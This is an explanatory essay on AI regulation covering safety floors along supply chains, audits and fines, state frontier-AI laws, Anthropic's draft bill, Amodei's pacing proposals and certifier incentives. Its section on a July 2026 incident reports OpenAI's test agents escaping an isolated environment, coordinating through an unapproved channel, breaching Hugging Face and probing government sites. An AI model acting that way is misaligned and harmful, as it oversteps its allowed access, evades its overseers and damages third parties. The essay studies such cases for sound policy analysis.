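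In their simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to safety, and each firm's cost rises with the square of its own improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. Suppose revenue is €400 million times the final level of safety, raising safety by x costs either firm €400 million times x², and the firms split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, the specialist raises safety by 0.25 from any starting level, because a further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The general developer knows that the specialist will add 0.25 in any case, so its own improvements add their full amount to final safety, and it also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.50 and revenue is €200 million. Each firm receives €100 million, spends €25 million and keeps €75 million.

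If the general developer did nothing, it would save €25 million, but safety would be only 0.25 and its half of the revenue would be €50 million, less than the €75 million it makes by investing.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule changes what happens if the general developer invests nothing. The specialist must then raise safety from 0 to 0.40 by itself, which costs €64 million. It receives half of €160 million and keeps €16 million, which is better than leaving the market with nothing. The general developer receives the other €80 million without spending anything, so it does better than before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

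| Safety floor | Level the general developer reaches | Final safety | General developer's profit (€ million) | Specialist's profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 80 | 16 |
| 1.00 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 166 | 0 |
| 0.30 on the general developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 74 | 85 |
| 0.50 on the general developer and 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

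In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. A lower floor changes nothing, because the general developer would earn less than €75 million by relying on it. The harmful range is wider when the general developer takes more of the revenue, starting at about 0.44 if its share is a quarter and at about 0.31 if its share is three quarters. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak floor on the specialist always makes the product less safe as long as both firms receive part of the revenue.

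A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but the general developer shifts so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist makes no profit. A real specialist would probably demand a larger share or leave the market. The table leaves this out by fixing the split at half, whereas in the full model the firms negotiate after seeing the rules. Even with negotiation, Laufer and colleagues found that a floor of 0.49 backfired under four standard theories of how firms bargain.

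Floors on both firms give a better result. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm earns €25 million more than it would without regulation. The firms could not have reached this outcome by a promise alone, because once the general developer had spent €100 million to bring the model to 0.50, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. The specialist would then earn €125 million, and the general developer would earn €50 million, which is less than it earns with no agreement. The general developer can foresee this and would not spend the money. A legal floor on the specialist makes the specialist's promise credible, and a floor on the general developer stops it from leaving the safety work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

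These results, and the joint gain in profit from two floors, depend on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If customers paid nothing for it, neither firm would invest in it without regulation, and a weak floor could not make matters worse. A weak floor is therefore most likely to backfire for qualities that buyers notice and value, such as reliable answers. It is much less likely to backfire for catastrophic risks to outsiders, where developers may already be spending too little.

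The EU's current rules are closest to a floor on the general developer alone, which improves safety slightly in the example. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will add a floor on many specialists. But the two sets of duties cover different dangers. A general developer must reduce the risk that its model helps with a cyberattack, but for unfair hiring decisions it mostly just has to give its customers information. For that kind of harm, the EU will have something close to a floor on the specialist alone. If the standard for specialists is weak, general developers could stop doing some of the work they do now and leave it to their customers.

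### Audits, fines and subsidies along the supply chain

In Tsoy's model, which has one provider and several competing firms, regulation does not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modeling competition and bargaining directly.

The equations also show a more specific reason, which is that the specialist in the game above adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, whereas each firm in Tsoy's model aims for a target and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. Suppose a firm wants 100 units of safety training. If the provider supplies 30, the firm adds 70, and if the provider supplies only 10, the firm adds 90. A legal minimum of 80 would change nothing, because the firm would reach 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 would raise the total to 120, and the provider would spend at least as much as before.

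The more realistic description depends on the work involved. A travel agency can train a chatbot to avoid giving bad advice about cancelled bookings, even if the provider did little to prevent it. The agency probably cannot fix a model whose basic training left it prone to deceiving people.

Tsoy compares several ways of raising safety spending:

| Measure | When it raises the final level of safety | Main drawback |
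|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the finished product | When it exceeds what firms would reach anyway | Firms may decide not to use AI |
| Audit of the provider's model | When it demands more than the firms' own target | The provider may leave the market |
| Fines for accidents | Whether the firms or the provider do the last of the safety work | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to the firms | When the firms do some of the safety work | Public money |
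| Subsidy to the provider | When the provider already does all of it | Public money |

Of these, the audit of the provider is closest to the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In the example, an audit that forced the provider to supply 50 units instead of 30 would lead the firm to cut its own contribution from 70 to 50, so the product would be no safer. The audit could still save money, because every firm can use the provider's work, while each firm's own training benefits only that firm. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, the same kind of rule raises final safety directly. The two models lead to different conclusions about whether modest rules for the provider make products safer.

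A subsidy has to go to the right party. While the firms are still making up the difference, money for the provider only moves work from them to it. Fines for accidents avoid this problem, because they raise the target of whoever does the last of the work. (The AI Act's fines are different, since they punish a breach of duty whether or not anyone was hurt.)

A subsidy to the provider can still correct another failure. The firms would often gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so no such payment is made. A government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

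Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, in which audits always detect violations and fines are large enough to prevent them. The AI Office is far from being able to enforce the Act this well. The model also leaves out the catastrophic risks that the Act's strictest duties are meant to address. Even for everyday errors, its main measure of welfare adds company profits to what customers gain from buying the product, but omits the harm customers suffer from accidents. The finding that strict rules can lower welfare is therefore a weak argument against them.

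## Harm before release: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The European rules apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the market. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. Much of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never released, so the breach shows which kinds of regulation cover what a developer does with a model before releasing it.

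### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to its technical report on the incident, it ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents got out of this environment and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

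An internal-only research model carried out most of the intrusion, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the "dataset workers" in Hugging Face's live systems, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

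Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, but METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to have deep access after such incidents, so that they can find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

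### Which tools would have applied

Release approval would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was not offering the research model to anyone. A regulator could have examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but probably with its normal safeguards on.

A product standard would have missed the breach for the same reason, and it could make accidents of this kind more likely. A rule that required developers to check whether their models can carry out cyberattacks would require tests much like OpenAI's. In the first section's example, testing cost 30 and reduced the expected harm from 50 to 10. If the test also carried a 1% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of harm, the expected harm after testing would be 20. The reduction of 30 would only equal the cost of the test, so society would gain nothing from the mandate. A testing mandate therefore also needs a rule about how developers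 run the tests.

Liability would have applied, since Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. According to OpenAI's report, agents used one of its internal systems to communicate in May and caused an outage in early July. This history would help Hugging Face show that the danger was foreseeable. But without the punitive damages that Weil proposes, OpenAI would owe only for the harm done, which was probably small relative to the company's size.

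A profit cap does not forbid dangerous tests or make a developer pay for the harm they cause. A lower limit on investors' returns might have made OpenAI less hurried and so more careful, but it would not have changed how the agents went about solving their test. The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee was better placed to help because it can require precautions.

### What OpenAI lost and what it changed

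The breach led OpenAI to pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had also probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

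OpenAI imposed these pauses on itself, which suggests that a developer has reasons to slow down after an accident even without a fine, such as its reputation and the fear of something worse. The pauses are weaker evidence of care before an accident, given the warnings OpenAI missed.

In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter limits on network access, more isolated test environments, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central incident-response team. It also concluded that its product guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had better safeguards on its customers' use of its models than on its own research. Nearly all of the promised changes concern the company's infrastructure and procedures, and an inspector who saw only the finished model could not tell whether OpenAI had made them.

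### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American law on frontier AI should regulate large developers as companies and rely less on rules triggered by a particular model or use. (Ball joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.) The breach happened a year after they published it and supports their first premise, that some serious risks do not come from the properties of any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent is combined with a weaker model that has unpublished knowledge about biological threats.

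They also argue that lawmakers have no reliable way to identify dangerous models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Reasoning models also do better when they have more time to think, which a measure of training computation leaves out.

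The amount of computation is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether to count the computation that generates training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer repeats. Companies could then arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about how to measure these properties and which ones matter. They also think such a law, like liability, would discourage developers from looking for these properties, because finding one would bring them under the law.

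Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses are a poor substitute, because the people who use a model can seldom detect a flaw that arose in training and may be harmed by it. Such rules can also burden very many businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They think a small firm that posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

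The remaining premise is that companies are easier to identify than dangerous models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and these change more slowly than their products. Their illustrative law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one product at a time, which suits drugs because they are slow to develop and, once finished, rarely become more dangerous through the firm's later actions.

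Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules on models and uses, but they do not commit to particular duties. They see the main task for now as helping the government and the public learn how large the risks are. Their case for using a company's size to decide whom a law covers is stronger than their case against rules about models, because a law can apply only to companies that spend $1 billion and still require them to test their models.

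### Open models, incumbents and paper compliance

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken any rule that applies to large companies. Such a rule can govern how a large developer decides whether to publish a model. But the people who download the model may spend almost nothing on research, so the rule does not cover them. A developer that spends $500 million a year, or one based abroad, may also publish a dangerous model.

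Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to expect this problem to grow. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which entity-based rules would cover. They describe "non-model gains", which are improvements in AI capabilities that don't come from a better underlying model. These gains can come from giving a model more computation for each answer, connecting it to tools, or combining it with secret data. With one technique for using extra computation, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. As such methods improve, criminals may find it easier to use an open model than to defeat the safeguards on a closed one.

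That evidence supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about training computation but also counts against their alternative, because people outside the big developers can make many of these improvements cheaply. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules on models and add rules for companies, systems built on models, AI agents and cloud computing providers.

Regulation could also help large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A high spending threshold avoids much of this problem by exempting small companies. It might still discourage a company that spends $950 million from growing, or lead it to move some work to a partner, so the law would have to count closely related firms together. It also leaves the regulator dealing with a handful of very rich companies that know far more about the technology than it does, which makes it easier for them to influence the rules.

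Companies may also comply with the rules without becoming safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. The blogger cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with Californian law while keeping a separate safety policy. This objection is probably stronger against rules on procedures than against product tests, because it is easier to check that a plan exists than that staff follow it. Independent evaluators who work inside the company could help, but thezvi adds that the developers who promised them employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

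### How company rules relate to incentives and products

Calling a rule entity-based describes whom it covers, and it leaves open what the rule makes them do. A government can therefore apply either incentives or conditions to a whole company or to a single model:

| | Changes what the firm or its staff gain or lose | Sets conditions they must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Applies because of the company | The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses | A duty to isolate all internal test environments |
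| Applies because of the model | A tax on the expected harm from a model | Release approval |

The duty to isolate test environments comes closest to addressing the breach. It applies even if the company never sells the model it is testing, so it is not a product-based rule. It also prescribes a specific precaution, while an incentive would let the firm choose its own. Incentives for the whole company, such as higher insurance premiums for firms with weak test environments, can still support the duty.

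Entity-based rules share a weakness with product rules, because an official still has to know which precautions to require. Before July, a regulator might well have accepted the isolation OpenAI had in place. A duty to report early warnings might have helped more, since agents had already behaved unexpectedly in May.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California passed the first, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to resemble California's law more closely. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

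| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
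| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

These thresholds depend on both the model and the company. A large company is exempt if it has never trained a model above the computation threshold, and a start-up that has trained one is exempt from the main duties. The thresholds still have the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047, but once a developer has one covered model, it must address some risks across its business.

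California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

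It is less clear that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision might apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the breach revealed about catastrophic risk.

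The fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic takes in $1 million in roughly eight minutes and the equivalent of the EU's maximum fine in about 11 days. Neither state law requires approval before a release.

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three laws. He says the company feared that detailed rules would miss the real dangers while those were still unclear, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later.

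The value of that evidence depends on how officials use it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) considers California's choices in implementing SB 53 important for AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. A state would learn little from only filing the reports, but with the staff to check them, it could notice that a company's tests were becoming more dangerous.

### What Washington has done

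President Trump's administration has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges, and it has rejected calls for more oversight. But it has restricted access to AI models at least once. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the two models as the company's most advanced.

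The episode shows that a government can withdraw a powerful model without an AI safety law. Export controls differ from release approval because they restrict what foreigners may obtain and set no safety test for a developer to pass. Developers also could not tell from the episode what precautions would keep their next model available.

In June, Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI did not go far enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

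### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, the press reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

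The numbers match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to identify the risks that a developer must plan for. The draft bill instead uses them as the minimum for stopping a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. The Hugging Face breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To stop the tests, the government would have had to know about them and persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

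Other parts of the bill could have helped with that. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, they would require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each company as well as its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator could still replace a strict one.

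Anthropic defends the bill as sensible, and a spokesperson told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that it follows the framework the company had promoted since June. That framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring regular reports on a developer's overall risk. A high bar for intervention also has some merit, because an official who could block any model at will might do so for political reasons, and a judge is a check on that.

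Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

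Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the core of the laws the company helped pass. Technology companies complain that differing state laws are expensive to follow. Most Democrats in Congress have resisted overriding them.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) proposed much stronger legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would also admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares this arrangement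 to banking supervision.

The remaining two principles concern speed. Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match, though Amodei gives no figures for those levels. He also suggests that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. The developer could use the model for safety work during that time. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next one without human involvement.

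These rules would have covered OpenAI's research model, because they apply to internal use and require an assessment of security and monitoring. An assessor might still have misjudged the test environment, as OpenAI did. But outside evaluators already in the company in May might have taken the warning signs more seriously.

The waiting period would delay progress by less than its length, because the company could keep working with its older models. If a new model made research twice as fast as its predecessor does, 60 days of work with the old model would achieve as much as 30 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would delay progress by 30 days.

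Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which on the same assumption would cause a seven-day delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short and supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits would cause a total delay of 42 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of six to nine months.

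Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a concrete benefit, though the number doesn't show how serious the problems were.

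Bullock praised the essay but predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong laws, because the only federal bill it had promoted was not meant to do what the essay describes. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thought the waiting periods would still let the industry come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of seeking rules that people with ties to Anthropic would enforce against its competitors. Developers' self-interest is a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators instead of them, though it does not make a developer's proposal wrong.

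Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, which is hard to reconcile with his company's October draft. He also thinks a developer that follows the rules should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, whereas California's SB 813 offers certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who reject merely slowing AI development, introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September, after several incidents in which models escaped their developers' safeguards. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according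 to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

The case for a ban rests on doubts about all the alternatives. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so regulators who judge models one at a time will approve some that they should have stopped. Companies would then continue dangerous work with official approval. A pause avoids that error because it applies even if no test has shown a model to be dangerous, and it would have covered OpenAI's research as well as its products.

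Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI, believes that developers can build it safely, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if others paused. thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead to accept more delay, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Whether AI can be made safe is harder to settle, and thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that it can without explaining why.

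The permanent ban also needs its own way to measure AI abilities. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual tasks but not others, so officials would have to decide which abilities count and test for them during development. If those tests are as unreliable as Westover and Sheffield believe, the ban could miss a dangerous model or stop a harmless one. The temporary pause is easier to enforce because it could apply to all large training runs, but it would also stop work that poses little risk.

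## Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A government can apply both kinds of rule to the same firm and relax one in return for the other. A developer that meets a safety standard receives a safe harbour, which is protection from some liability. The standard sets conditions on the developer or its models, while the protection weakens an incentive to take care. California's legislature considered this exchange for AI in 2025 but dropped it before the bill became law. The United States has combined licences with limited liability for nuclear plants since 1957.

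### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined would have to show its chosen body that it met a heightened standard of care, and in return nobody could sue it in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write malware, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

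Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, while the government keeps the power to withdraw their licences. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI would therefore have remained liable for the Hugging Face breach.

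Ball compares developers to phone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself says that only developers can take primary responsibility for some precautions, including monitoring for illicit requests. The more a developer can do to prevent misuse, the more a safe harbour weakens its incentive to do so.

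### How the protection disappeared from SB 813

California's SB 813 started as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the text with a plan much like Ball's. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier.

The first AI draft went further than Ball's proposal. A certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence covered a model's own failures as well as misuse, and protected businesses that deployed the model as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving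 system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also feared that deployers would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

Consumer lawyers and technology trade groups both opposed the draft, and McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025. A later rewrite removed it.

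| | Draft of March 2025 | Amendment of April 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the certifiers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit | Complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional | Court presumes due care, but the victim can present evidence against it | Evidence that the court may weigh |
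| Who gets special protection | Developers, deployers and users | Developers | Nobody |
| Must a developer take part? | No | No | No |

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no longer includes the safe harbour. Instead, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The legislature added this clause after a hearing in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The clause probably changes little, because courts could already take compliance with a sound standard into account, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out a year earlier. Under another clause, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a firm liable.

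Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* still tells businesses that an audit can help reduce their liability. That is true only in that a good audit may persuade a jury. If an audit recorded a danger that the developer then ignored, it would help the victim's case instead.

Without the safe harbour, a developer has less reason to volunteer for certification, though it might still want a certificate to reassure customers and government buyers. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so the state does not have to offer them anything in return.

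### What the exchange gains and loses

Negligence law leaves a developer unsure what a court will later consider reasonable care. A published standard reduces that uncertainty by listing the precautions a careful firm would take, which both the developer and a court can consult. But if complying with the standard is a complete defense, a victim can no longer argue that the developer should have done more, and the developer has no legal reason to exceed the standard.

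The developer in the earlier example earns 100 from an untested release, with expected harm of 50, or 70 from a tested one, with expected harm of 10. After testing, it can add a safeguard that costs 3 and cuts the expected harm to 4. It is strictly liable but expects to pay for only part of the harm, because some victims will not sue or cannot prove their case. A certificate requires the test but not the safeguard, and it protects the developer from every claim.

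| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay for | Without a safe harbour | Net benefit to society | With a safe harbour | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Releases untested | 50 | Releases untested | 50 |
| 60% to 72% | Releases untested | 50 | Tests only | 60 |
| Above 72% | Tests and adds the safeguard | 63 | Tests only | 60 |

In the middle row, the safe harbour leads the developer to run a test it would otherwise skip. In the bottom row, liability alone would have led the developer to run the test and adopt the safeguard, so the safe harbour makes things worse. In the top row, the developer expects to pay so little in damages that protection from lawsuits isn't worth the cost of the test. A safe harbour can therefore attract only developers who face a substantial risk of liability.

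The April 2025 amendment would have done less to weaken developers' incentive to add the safeguard. Under negligence law, a developer that omits the safeguard could owe damages for the whole remaining harm of 10, because the safeguard was clearly worth its cost. It will add the safeguard if it thinks victims would win more than 30% of the time. A complete defence lowers that chance to zero, while a presumption lowers it by an amount that depends on how much evidence victims can get. The final law hardly affects victims' chance of winning.

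All of this assumes that the certificate requires a good test. Suppose a lenient certifier accepts a superficial check that costs 5 and lowers the expected harm only to 45. A developer with this certificate keeps 95, so any developer that expects to pay for more than a tenth of the harm will buy one. Society gets 50, no more than from an untested release, even where full liability would have produced 63.

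### Who keeps the certifiers strict

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. Under the first draft, a certifier that did so risked only losing its licence. In Ball's version, its clients would also lose their protection from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to choose a careful certifier. But if most of the leading developers used the same certifier, an official might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose them all to lawsuits.

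Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market of this kind. Every AI company has to work with a licensed private regulator, whereas certification in California is voluntary. Each regulator decides whether to be strict or lenient. A strict one pays for better staff and tools and catches some unsafe companies, while a lenient one catches none. The companies see which kind they face and then decide whether to develop safely. Regulators in the model are lenient because strictness costs money. Wanting to please clients, which is the committee's worry, would be an additional reason.

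Suppose strictness costs a regulator 1 per company, the government can pay it 3, and the companies behave safely only under a strict regulator. The regulator's profit per company is then:

| What the government pays for | If the regulator is strict | If the regulator is lenient | What the regulator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | Lenient |
| Every company, whatever happens | 2 | 3 | Lenient |
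| Each unsafe company it catches | −1 | 0 | Lenient |
| Every company, unless it misses an unsafe one | 2 | 0 | Strict |

Paying regulators for catching unsafe companies defeats itself, because a strict regulator scares its companies into behaving safely, then has nobody to catch and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the last arrangement, which they call "vigilant incentives". It rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe work as well as for finding it.

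Even a well-paid regulator has to be good enough to deter. The model builds on the evolutionary race described earlier. When unsafe companies moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers needed incentives only at disaster risks between 33% and 78%. Within that range, the payoffs imply these minimum detection rates, if the prize is large and the regulator stops any company it catches:

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Share of unsafe companies the regulator must catch |
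|---|---|
| 35% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 12% |

In the model, a regulator is most necessary when unsafe work is fairly likely to succeed, because that is when companies' own fear of disaster restrains them least. Weaker penalties also raise the share of unsafe companies that the regulator has to catch. If the penalty only slows a company to half the speed of a safe rival, the regulator has to catch about half of unsafe companies when the risk of disaster is 50%. Nobody knows whether today's evaluators could catch that many.

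Strict regulators can also slow companies down when the risk is low. For that reason, Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments, except where AI could do great harm to outsiders. They find that a regulatory market balances the two dangers better than direct government regulation does when the risk is uncertain. However, the government can withhold payment only if it learns that a regulator missed a danger. It needs its own inspectors to discover this before a catastrophe does the harm, because a penalty afterward comes too late.

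California's final law has a weak version of this incentive. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing certifiers, so one that missed something important could lose its future fees. The fee may not depend on the result, but the developer pays it and, as under Anthropic's draft bill, can replace a strict certifier.

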